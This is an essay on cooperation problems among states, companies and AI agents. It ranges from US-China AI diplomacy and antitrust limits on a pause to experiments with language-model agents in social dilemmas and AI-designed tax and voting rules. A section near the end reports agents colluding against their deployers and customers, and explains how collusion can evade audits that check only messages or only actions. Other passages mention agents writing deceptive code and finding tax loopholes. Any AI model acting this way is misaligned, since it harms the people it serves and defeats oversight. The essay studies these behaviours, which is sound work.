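In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could retaliate before a rival gains sole control of superintelligence. They argue that a state would sabotage the rival's project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is restraint within the rules because no state has to sign an agreement. But each state has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, and a false alarm could start a war.

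A joint project would deal with the commitment problem more directly. If Ann and Ben trained the next model together and could only run it together, neither could use it to get ahead of the other. They would still need inspectors to stop either of them from building a second model in secret.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

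An incident channel changes the game slightly by giving each government a quick way to tell the other that an attack was an accident. Without one, the other government could mistake a runaway American system for a deliberate operation and retaliate. The channel is much less useful for catching a violation that one side wants to hide, because that side can lie in its messages.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. It would also be difficult to enforce, because satellite photographs can show a missile launcher but not whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Each country may still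 keep a human involved for its own reasons, but in that case the agreement needs no enforcement and changes little.

Three days before the presidents met, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. This changed the rules for Chinese developers without their agreement, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The restriction may help the United States keep its lead. It also makes a limit based on existing computing power less attractive to China, because accepting one would make China's disadvantage permanent.

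Trump said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His position makes an international body with the power to inspect and punish unlikely while he is in office, but it does not rule out a narrow agreement on accidents or testing.

### Objections to coordination

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether there is a race worth stopping. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt it. They favour policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict who can build AI, because they fear such restrictions would concentrate power. If they are right, developers lose little by competing and no one is about to gain a decisive lead, so a pause would have drawbacks and few benefits.

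Bessent has a different objection. He may accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a slowdown, because he expects China to use the time to catch up. Reliable monitoring of both countries could address that concern. It would not satisfy someone who wants the United States to win whatever China does and sees no pause as better than racing.

Even companies that want to slow down together face a problem under American antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement. The Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. It proposes clearer legal protection for companies that cooperate on safety.

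The same law makes it easier for companies to cooperate over the rules than within them. It generally lets competitors lobby together for a restriction that they could not lawfully agree on in private. Companies that fear a lawsuit over a joint pause can therefore ask the government to require the pause. This may partly explain why employees who wanted to be able to slow down addressed their statement to the US government.

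But companies can lobby for rules that hurt their rivals. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain regulations that work as an anti-competitive "moat". If an audit costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but all of it for a company with revenue of $50 million.

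The large companies would then have something like Gruber's go-it-alone power, since smaller developers would have to accept rules that others had written or leave the market. Legislators can reduce this danger by applying the rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so that a small company pays nothing until it trains a very large model. If small models become dangerous too, the rules would miss them, and extending the rules to cover them would make companies that had no part in the race pay for audits.

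## Can AI agents cooperate under given rules, and make rules of their own?

People have begun to let AI agents negotiate, buy and make bookings for them. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a user without asking about each step. Suppose Ann and Ben each send an agent to play one round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to earn as much as possible. Both agents defect, and each user gets 1 instead of 3, although neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses the term "delegation games" for situations like this, in which several people each have an agent acting for them.

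Training agents to be generous would not solve the problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and that an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it can get a better deal. Ann would also have a reason to replace a generous agent, because she gets 0 if hers always cooperates and Ben's defects. Choosing an agent is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma.

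*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), prepared for the workshop at which Fearon spoke, lists four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It illustrates all four with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communication to interpret a police officer's wave. Commitment matters when one car will make room for another only if the other is sure to keep moving. Institutions include informal norms as well as formal arrangements such as a charge for driving on busy roads.

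These headings don't match Fearon's two problems one to one. Understanding mostly helps an agent play a given game well. Communication does too, but a new radio link between cars changes the information available to each car, and so changes the game. A binding commitment changes the available actions or their payoffs. An institution can be a norm that is an equilibrium of the existing game, like in-group policing, or a rule that changes the payoffs, like a road charge.

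### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could manage a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if each takes 11, they empty the lake in the fourth month.

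Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but its agents kept the resource going for the full twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs. Most models never managed it. Several used up everything in the first month, so each agent got about 20 units when it could have got 120 if they had all taken less.

Agents overused the resource less when they could talk. The resource also lasted longer when the agents' instructions prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But when a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of successful runs fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

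These models are much older than current ones. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the lake simulation with eight newer models, most of them small. Without any power to make laws, the agents sustained the lake for all twelve rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs. That suggests progress, but the two results are not directly comparable because Rehm's agents also had to catch enough to survive. In both simulations, all the agents had the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version where one agent may take everything left in the pool, which is closer to the unequal power that Krasner and Gruber studied.

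### Rewards, threats and changing partners

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back about 0.23 of each token it contributes, while the seven together get 1.6. Each agent also chose whether to join a group with sanctions, where a member could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one.

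Agents based on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people in an earlier human experiment. They nearly always joined the group with sanctions, but gave almost only rewards there, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Agents based on o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions 28 per cent of the time. Both models are out of date, and later evidence suggests that reasoning does not fully explain the difference.

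In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and five newer model setups on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The newer models nearly always defected when they played once, whether or not they reasoned first. But Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal. An agent told to maximise its own points should defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result doesn't show that these models can't cooperate.

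Repeating the games increased cooperation. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, well above the 50 per cent needed for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used. Across the four games, agents with a fixed partner achieved 59 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 7 per cent in a single round. When they changed partners every round and saw only each new partner's record, they achieved 32 per cent. Also showing them the records of their partners' earlier partners reduced this to 23 per cent, perhaps because the models handled the longer histories badly.

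Other experiments in 2026 found that agents aim their punishments poorly. This matters because the threat of punishment gives a player a reason to cooperate only if cooperating will spare that player. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in groups of four could pay to punish one another, but cooperation did not increase because they punished the wrong players. The models most prone to this already did it in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge, so revenge was not the reason. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models, although it raises them in human groups.

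### Agents from different companies

Agents can also fail to agree because different companies have trained them to divide gains differently. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 100 from a joint project to which Ann contributes 80 per cent of the resources and Ben contributes 20. Ann's agent comes from a company that trains its agents to divide gains in proportion to contributions, and Ben's comes from one that trains its agents to divide them equally. Either convention works between agents from the same company. But here Ann's agent demands 80 and Ben's demands 50, which add up to more than the 100 available.

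Training each agent longer with copies of itself would not help, because a copy always shares the agent's convention. Neither agent can safely give way to every demand, since others would exploit it. If they deal with each other repeatedly, each may interpret the other's demand as a defection and retaliate. Dafoe and colleagues raise a similar problem for self-driving cars, asking whether different brands could coordinate well enough to travel close together in a convoy.

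Companies could reduce the danger by training agents with a wide range of partners or by publishing a common convention. But the companies might disagree about the convention for the same reason that Ann and Ben do. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they agree on the best outcome. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt.

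### Reading each other's code

Programs can change the game in ways that governments hardly can. A program can follow fixed instructions that the other side has read in advance, whereas a government cannot show a rival exactly how it will decide in every situation or stop its successors from deciding differently.

Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to play their Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. Ann's program cooperates if Ben's is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both get 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing only their own program, so the two programs form what game theorists call a program equilibrium. Ann and Ben can cooperate this way without repeated play or a court to enforce an agreement.

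Exchanging code changes what the players know, so agreeing to do it is cooperation over the rules. But two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, so Ann and Ben still have to select a good equilibrium. Ann's program is also brittle, because it would defect against a copy with one extra space. Researchers have proposed more tolerant programs, such as ones that cooperate if they can prove certain things about the other program's code.

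Ann must also be sure that the code she reads is the code that will run. She could not learn a language model's strategy by reading the billions of numbers inside it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore had models write down their strategies as short programs, which then played for them.

The researchers first tested how well models could predict what such programs would do. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers had replaced every meaningful name in the code. Predicting how a program treats a partner that sometimes defects would be harder, and Ann may not want to risk much money on a test that is wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

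In a second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote new programs over ten rounds, each time after reading their opponent's previous one. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not do substantially better than their opponents. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both spotting and hiding tricks.

### Contracts that take effect automatically

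Without a court, a defector could refuse to pay Ann and Ben's fine. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) removed that option for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any agent can veto it. If they all accept, they can still act as they like, but the simulation makes the transfers automatically.

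One of their test games has an orchard beside a polluted river. Agents get a reward for eating apples but none for cleaning the river, and apples grow only when the river is clean. Selfish agents therefore all look for apples and leave the river dirty. With contracts, one agent can offer to pay another for each stretch of river it cleans. Agents trained with the researchers' method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller directing all of them.

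Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, agents reach the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats. This result is stronger than the folk theorem, which allows both good and bad equilibria. But it depends on the procedure: when Tewolde and colleagues instead had all agents propose contracts and then vote, universal defection remained an equilibrium.

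The highest total can be divided very unequally. In Ann and Ben's game, mutual cooperation yields 6 in total, and each gets 1 without a contract. If only Ann can propose a contract, she can offer terms that give Ben barely more than 1 and keep nearly 5 for herself, because Ben, like the voters facing the school board, can only accept the offer or go without a contract.

Outside a simulation, someone has to run the payment system and decide whether the river is clean. Software can collect a payment immediately from an account it controls, which is easier than collecting a fine from a government. But a false report about the river would trigger a wrong payment just as quickly.

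### A better game with the same winner

Commitment can also make disagreement worse. If Ann's agent and Ben's agent each bind themselves to demand 60 per cent before learning what the other has done, neither can back down. The agents could sign a contract beforehand to avoid this, but they may disagree about what would happen without one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes to a game that avoid that disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone, so nobody has to predict how the agents would play.

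*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Ann and Ben each have an agent that can dare or swerve. Ben's agent can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and Ben 0 whatever Ann's agent does. Ben's agent would never concede on its own, because swerving always brings Ben more. But 8 is more than Ann and Ben can earn together any other way, so Ann could pay Ben to concede and both could gain.

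Ann and Ben therefore agree that their agents will play for tokens, and that a binding contract will turn the result into real moves and payments. Here are the payoffs, Ann's first:

| What the agents choose | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Ann's dares, Ben's swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Ann's swerves, Ben's dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

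In the last three rows, Ben concedes and Ann gives him 3, 5 or 4 of her 8. If both agents choose to dare, the contract makes them actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better for either agent, so they should play the new game as they would have played the old one. No result is worse for anyone, and most are better.

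Ann and Ben could instead have agreed that Ben would concede and each would take 4. But if each expects to get 5 because the other's agent will swerve, both would refuse. Both can accept the new game, because it does them no harm if they are right and helps them if they are wrong. The new game doesn't solve the problem of equilibrium selection, and both agents may still dare, but the result is then less bad.

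Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under some assumptions about how the agents play, finding such an improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players' programs first calculate what their ordinary strategies would lead to. If those strategies would clash, the programs switch to a result that is better for both players.

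### Agents that vote on rules

Tewolde and colleagues let agents choose some of their own rules. Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and they then played under the winning contract if everyone accepted it. In other runs they chose a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan to make moves for any agent that delegates to it. A mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect if only one does. The agents achieved 70 per cent of the gain from full cooperation when they used mediators and 80 per cent when they used contracts.

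Fearon was less sure how AI could help design games than how it could help play them. In these experiments, agents did better when they could change the game than when they could only repeat it, but the researchers had already solved the hardest part by making every contract binding. Results also varied widely between models. With contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned from full cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 45 per cent. When the researchers simulated users switching to more successful models, cooperation became almost complete with either device.

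Rehm let his five agents write laws as short computer programs, for example to limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The system tested each proposal, showed the agents a preview of its effects and enforced it if a majority approved. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which no agent starved rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This rise could be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made.

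Lawmaking did not help when fish were scarce. Each agent needed 7 units a round, but the lake eventually yielded only 28, enough for four of the five. The agents often proposed to expel members but rarely passed such laws, and only 2.5 per cent of runs ended without starvation. When the agents started with a common fund of 100 units, they mostly shared out the savings, and the figure rose to 27.5 per cent. It rose to the same level when they were allowed to reason for longer, but in that case they expelled members.

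Rehm then kept one expulsion law the same and varied when it took effect. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, but 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. In two-thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the agents mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. Adding one sentence about duty or self-interest also moved the agents' willingness to accept their own expulsion from 2.5 to 91 per cent when fish were scarce.

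This sensitivity is a problem for safe Pareto improvements, which rely on agents playing two games the same way if the incentives are the same. Language-model agents may play differently if the contract describes the new game in different words. Users would have to test their agents on both games before relying on the guarantee.

Neither experiment shows whether agents, like the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, follow a rule more readily because they chose it. To find out, researchers would have to impose the same contracts and laws on other groups of agents and see whether those groups follow them less readily.

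### When agents cooperate against others

Suppose Ann and Ben run competing shops, and their agents set the prices. Each shop earns 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both compete, so cooperation adds 4 to the shops' combined profits. If high prices cost customers an extra 6, customers lose more than the shops gain. Contracts and mediators would help the agents keep prices high, just as they help agents keep a river clean. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion.

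Collusion can also harm the people who employ the agents. In *Colosseum* (2026), agents meant to work together on a task collude when some of them use a message board to pursue another goal. As a real example, the paper cites METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

According to *Colosseum*, an auditor has to examine both messages and actions, while existing evaluations examine at most one of them. Messages alone can mislead, because agents may discuss a plan and never carry it out, or collude without sending an incriminating message. For instance, their pricing programs might read each other's code and keep prices high only when they recognise a partner. Actions alone can also mislead, since higher costs may lead two shops to raise their prices without colluding.

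The auditor also needs to work out how much harm a suspected group has done. Suppose five agents could have scored 100 on a task but scored only 80, and two of them had been exchanging suspicious messages. The auditor keeps the other three agents' choices fixed and calculates the best score the two could have produced. If that score is 95, the two agents' choices account for 15 of the missing 20 points. They may still have made an honest mistake, so the auditor has to check whether their messages show another goal and whether their choices served it.

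Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that regulators and security teams could also inspect code that agents can read before it runs. This would help Ann and Ben's customers only if the auditor, and not just the other shop's agent, can see the code.

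## Could an AI design good rules for others?

The agents that wrote laws for their lake had to live under those laws. Fearon asked instead about a designer outside the game, "an AI of constitutional design" that would set the rules for others. He was less sure of this use of AI than of its use in playing games. Researchers have since trained AI systems to set taxes, share out a common fund and draft statements that a divided group can accept, and this work provides some evidence on his question.

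### How a designer chooses a rule

A designer, human or AI, has to choose a measure of how good an outcome is, predict how people would behave under each possible rule, and pick the rule with the best predicted outcome.

Imagine a large town where half the people are like Ann and half are like Ben. Someone who works *l* hours earns *wl*, and the effort counts as a loss of *l*²/2. Ann's *w* is 4 and Ben's is 2. The town taxes all income at a rate *t* and divides the revenue equally. People then do best by working (1 − *t*)*w* hours, so a higher tax makes them work less. These are their payoffs:

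| Tax rate | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| **40%** | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| **80%** | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

A designer that maximises the total payoff chooses no tax, while one that maximises the lowest payoff chooses a 40 per cent tax. Better calculation can't show which goal is right.

A designer with a good goal can also choose a bad rule if it predicts people's behaviour wrongly. If it assumes that people will work as many hours as they did without a tax, it will expect the 80 per cent rate to give Ben 6.8. He would get 1.7, less than with no tax. The economist Robert Lucas warned that past behaviour can be a poor guide to how people will respond to a new policy.

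### What people have reason to hide

Designers usually don't know what people want, and people may gain by lying about it. By the revelation principle, any result that a set of rules can produce in equilibrium can also come from rules under which the designer asks people for their private information and no one has a reason to lie if the others are honest.

Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both bid half their value in equilibrium. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and enter half of each as a bid. Neither bidder would then gain by understating their value, because the auctioneer already does it for them. A designer looking for the best possible rule can therefore limit the search to rules that make honesty worthwhile.

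In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this approach to prove a limit on what any designer can achieve. Suppose Ann owns a painting that Ben might buy. Each knows only their own value for it, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally, Ann would sell whenever Ben's value is higher than hers, but no rule can ensure this if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. Under the best feasible rule, Ann sells only when Ben's value exceeds hers by at least 1/4.

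The ideal rule would produce an average gain of 1/6, and the best feasible rule produces 9/64, or about 84 per cent as much. The feasible rule prevents 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

Ann and Ben can reach this limit with a simple procedure. Each names a price, and if Ben's is at least as high as Ann's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, Ann asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and Ben offers two-thirds of his plus 1/12. If her value is 0.4 and his is 0.6, she asks for 0.52 and he offers 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale could have benefited both.

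A more intelligent designer could beat this limit only by changing the conditions, for instance by learning about the two values from other data. An outsider could also subsidise the trade, but making every worthwhile sale happen would require a subsidy equal, on average, to the whole gain from trade.

AI has been more useful where the hard part is the calculation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who build such systems, notes that economists worked out how to maximise revenue from selling a single item more than 40 years ago, but have only partly solved the problem for two bidders and two items. A neural network called RegretNet recovered the best designs where economists had proved what they were, and earned more than earlier designs where they had not. But the citizens of a country, unlike a seller who wants revenue, do not already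 have a clear goal.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used a computer to search for good income taxes. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some agents earn more than others for the same work. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket every year, and the agents share the revenue equally. The agents learn by trial and error to get more income for less work, while the planner learns to raise a chosen measure of welfare.

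The researchers first tried the planner in a simpler economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the full economy with four agents, it beat Saez's formula by 8 per cent on a measure of average well-being that gives poorer agents more weight, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

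Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the richest agent led that agent to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorest. The agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years, but the planner still did better than the formula.

These gains depend on what the researchers chose to measure and what they let the agents do. Among the older taxes, the Saez tax always scored higher than a version of the American federal schedule on average well-being, but often scored lower on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking assumes people will not respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The agents could not, for example, emigrate or vote for lower taxes.

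Tacchetti and colleagues also doubt that voters would accept the results. They report that the original study produced marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. The planner's tax schedules varied between simulations, and Zheng and colleagues say the economies were too complex to explain the schedules intuitively. They warn against using the results as real policy.

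### A rule that wins votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on human behaviour to design rules, and let people judge them. Groups of four played an online game for real money. In each round one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then divided according to a rule.

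Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three simple rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| **In proportion to coins contributed** | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed** | 2.5 | 5.0 |

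Equal shares reward players who contribute nothing. Paying players by the number of coins they contribute preserves the inequality. Paying them by the fraction of their own coins they contribute helps the poorer players, but here the rich player gets back only half of what they put in and has little reason to keep contributing.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained an AI to design a rule that would win the imitators' votes. Its rule resembled payment by fraction, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New players tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted for one. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment by coins and 54.5 per cent against payment by fraction. When the starting inequality was greatest, it had no clear advantage over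 payment by fraction.

Overall, 57 per cent of players preferred the rule based on human behaviour to one from another designer, which was trained on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When coins were unequal, this second designer paid mainly the poorer players. The rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule still won 62 per cent of the votes against them.

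### A simpler rule that people preferred

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, examined a resource that can run out. A planner gives four players units from a pool that holds up to 200. The players keep some and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The pool usually collapsed when the planner gave everyone equal amounts. When it gave in proportion to what each player had just returned, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing received nothing, and so could never return anything again.

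An AI planner earned the players about 150 per cent more than the proportional rule did, and with less inequality. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The proportional rule works like permanent retaliation, while the AI planner's policy is closer to the limited punishments that let Ann and Ben recover from a mistake.

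The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the AI had learned. If the pool holds *R* units, the planner hands out a fraction (*R*/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. It divides all of a full pool of 200 equally, but only about a third of a pool of 190 and a tenth of a pool of 180. A retrained AI still earned the players more in total, but the players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

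This comparison favoured the simple rule, because players using it read an explanation of how it worked, while players using the AI read only what the AI aimed to do. But the simple rule would have an advantage in politics too, since people can read and debate it before they adopt it. The AI may have been useful mainly for showing the researchers what rule to write.

### Statements that a group can accept

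People may first need help finding out what they agree on. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to provide this help. Members of a group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The members rank these drafts themselves, criticise the winner and then rank revised versions.

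*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

These groups had no more than five members. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest a way to include 1,000 people. The machine would produce a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, then combine the tables' statements ten at a time, and finally combine the results. They say this still needs testing. A view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people hold it. People would also still have to read and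 write a lot, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

Some critics reject the Habermas Machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason together without having to agree. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. The machine's participants never talk to each other directly. That may help them be frank, but people who will live under the same constitution may also need to learn to trust one another.

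The participants also had little to gain by bluffing. A government, however, could overstate its demands to move the result in its favour if it knew that the machine looked for common ground between stated positions.

### Who chooses the goal?

In the town, Ann would like a designer that maximises the total payoff, and Ben would like one that maximises the lowest payoff. Their disagreement over taxes then becomes a disagreement over the designer's goal. A designer that maximises the sum of the three payoffs would recommend the pact that left Cara worse off, while one that maximises the lowest payoff would reject it.

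Koster and colleagues answer that people can vote on the results, so researchers don't have to choose a goal themselves. But someone still has to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and the researchers acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority.

A more modest use of AI avoids part of the dispute. The AI can look for rules, such as the 80 per cent tax, that are worse for everyone than some alternative, and discard them. Ann and Ben would still have to bargain over the remaining rules, but they would be less likely to settle on one that is bad for both.

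### From a game to a country

In the 2025 experiments, simulated players closely predicted the results of human groups, even under the simple rule, which was not used in their training. This is good evidence about a short online game with British and American players. For larger problems, Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the designer needs to know how people will behave under the new rule but can learn only from people who lived under old ones.

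*HCMD-zero* (2022) deals with this by starting from a random rule, testing it on people, improving it and testing again. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. A country can't try out seven constitutions, though it could test a smaller rule in a few towns. People might also behave strategically if they knew the designer was learning from them. For example, a rich player could refuse to contribute during the trials so that the designer learns to treat rich players gently.

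Every rule in the experiments took effect automatically, as in the students' votes on a fine, so they leave out Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians. Researchers could add officials to the simulation, let them take bribes and keep only the rules under which officials do better by staying honest. The AI Economist's agents found a way to avoid tax without being told to look for one, so such agents might also find loopholes in a draft constitution.

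Somebody still has to adopt the rule. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide which policies to put into practice. This makes the decision more legitimate and might also make the rule work better, since the students who voted for a fine cooperated more when the vote had decided whether to adopt it.

### A designer that a rival built

Suppose Ann's company builds the best AI for designing rules and offers to have it draft a treaty between her and Ben. Many treaties would leave both of them better off than no treaty, and the AI could choose the one that suits Ann best. Ben also has reason to keep his private information from it. The revelation principle assumes that the designer will use people's answers only as the rules allow. If Ben tells the AI he would give up 40 per cent of a territory to avoid a war, and Ann sees his answer, she will demand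 40 per cent.

The experiments did not test this, because no player owned the designer. More general evidence on trust in AI is mixed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But Tessler and colleagues report that participants found the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than those of human mediators. In the redistribution game, the players did not know whether a human or an AI was dividing the fund. Koster and colleagues say the players might have preferred the human if they had known.

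Ben can use a proposal without trusting its source. He can ask his own advisers, or his own AI, how the treaty would affect him, and checking a draft is usually easier than writing a good one. He could also insist on choosing his role after Ann's designer has written the rules, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. Ann would then want both roles to be equally attractive. This method works for a rule about who chairs a meeting, but not for a pause in AI development, because the leading company and its rival can't swap roles.

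Protecting Ben's private information is partly a technical problem. Dafoe and colleagues say cryptography and trusted hardware might help with commitment problems. The right cryptography could also let Ann and Ben find out whether any treaty would satisfy both without showing each other their answers. They would first have to agree on which program to run, including the goal it should use to choose among the treaties that qualify.
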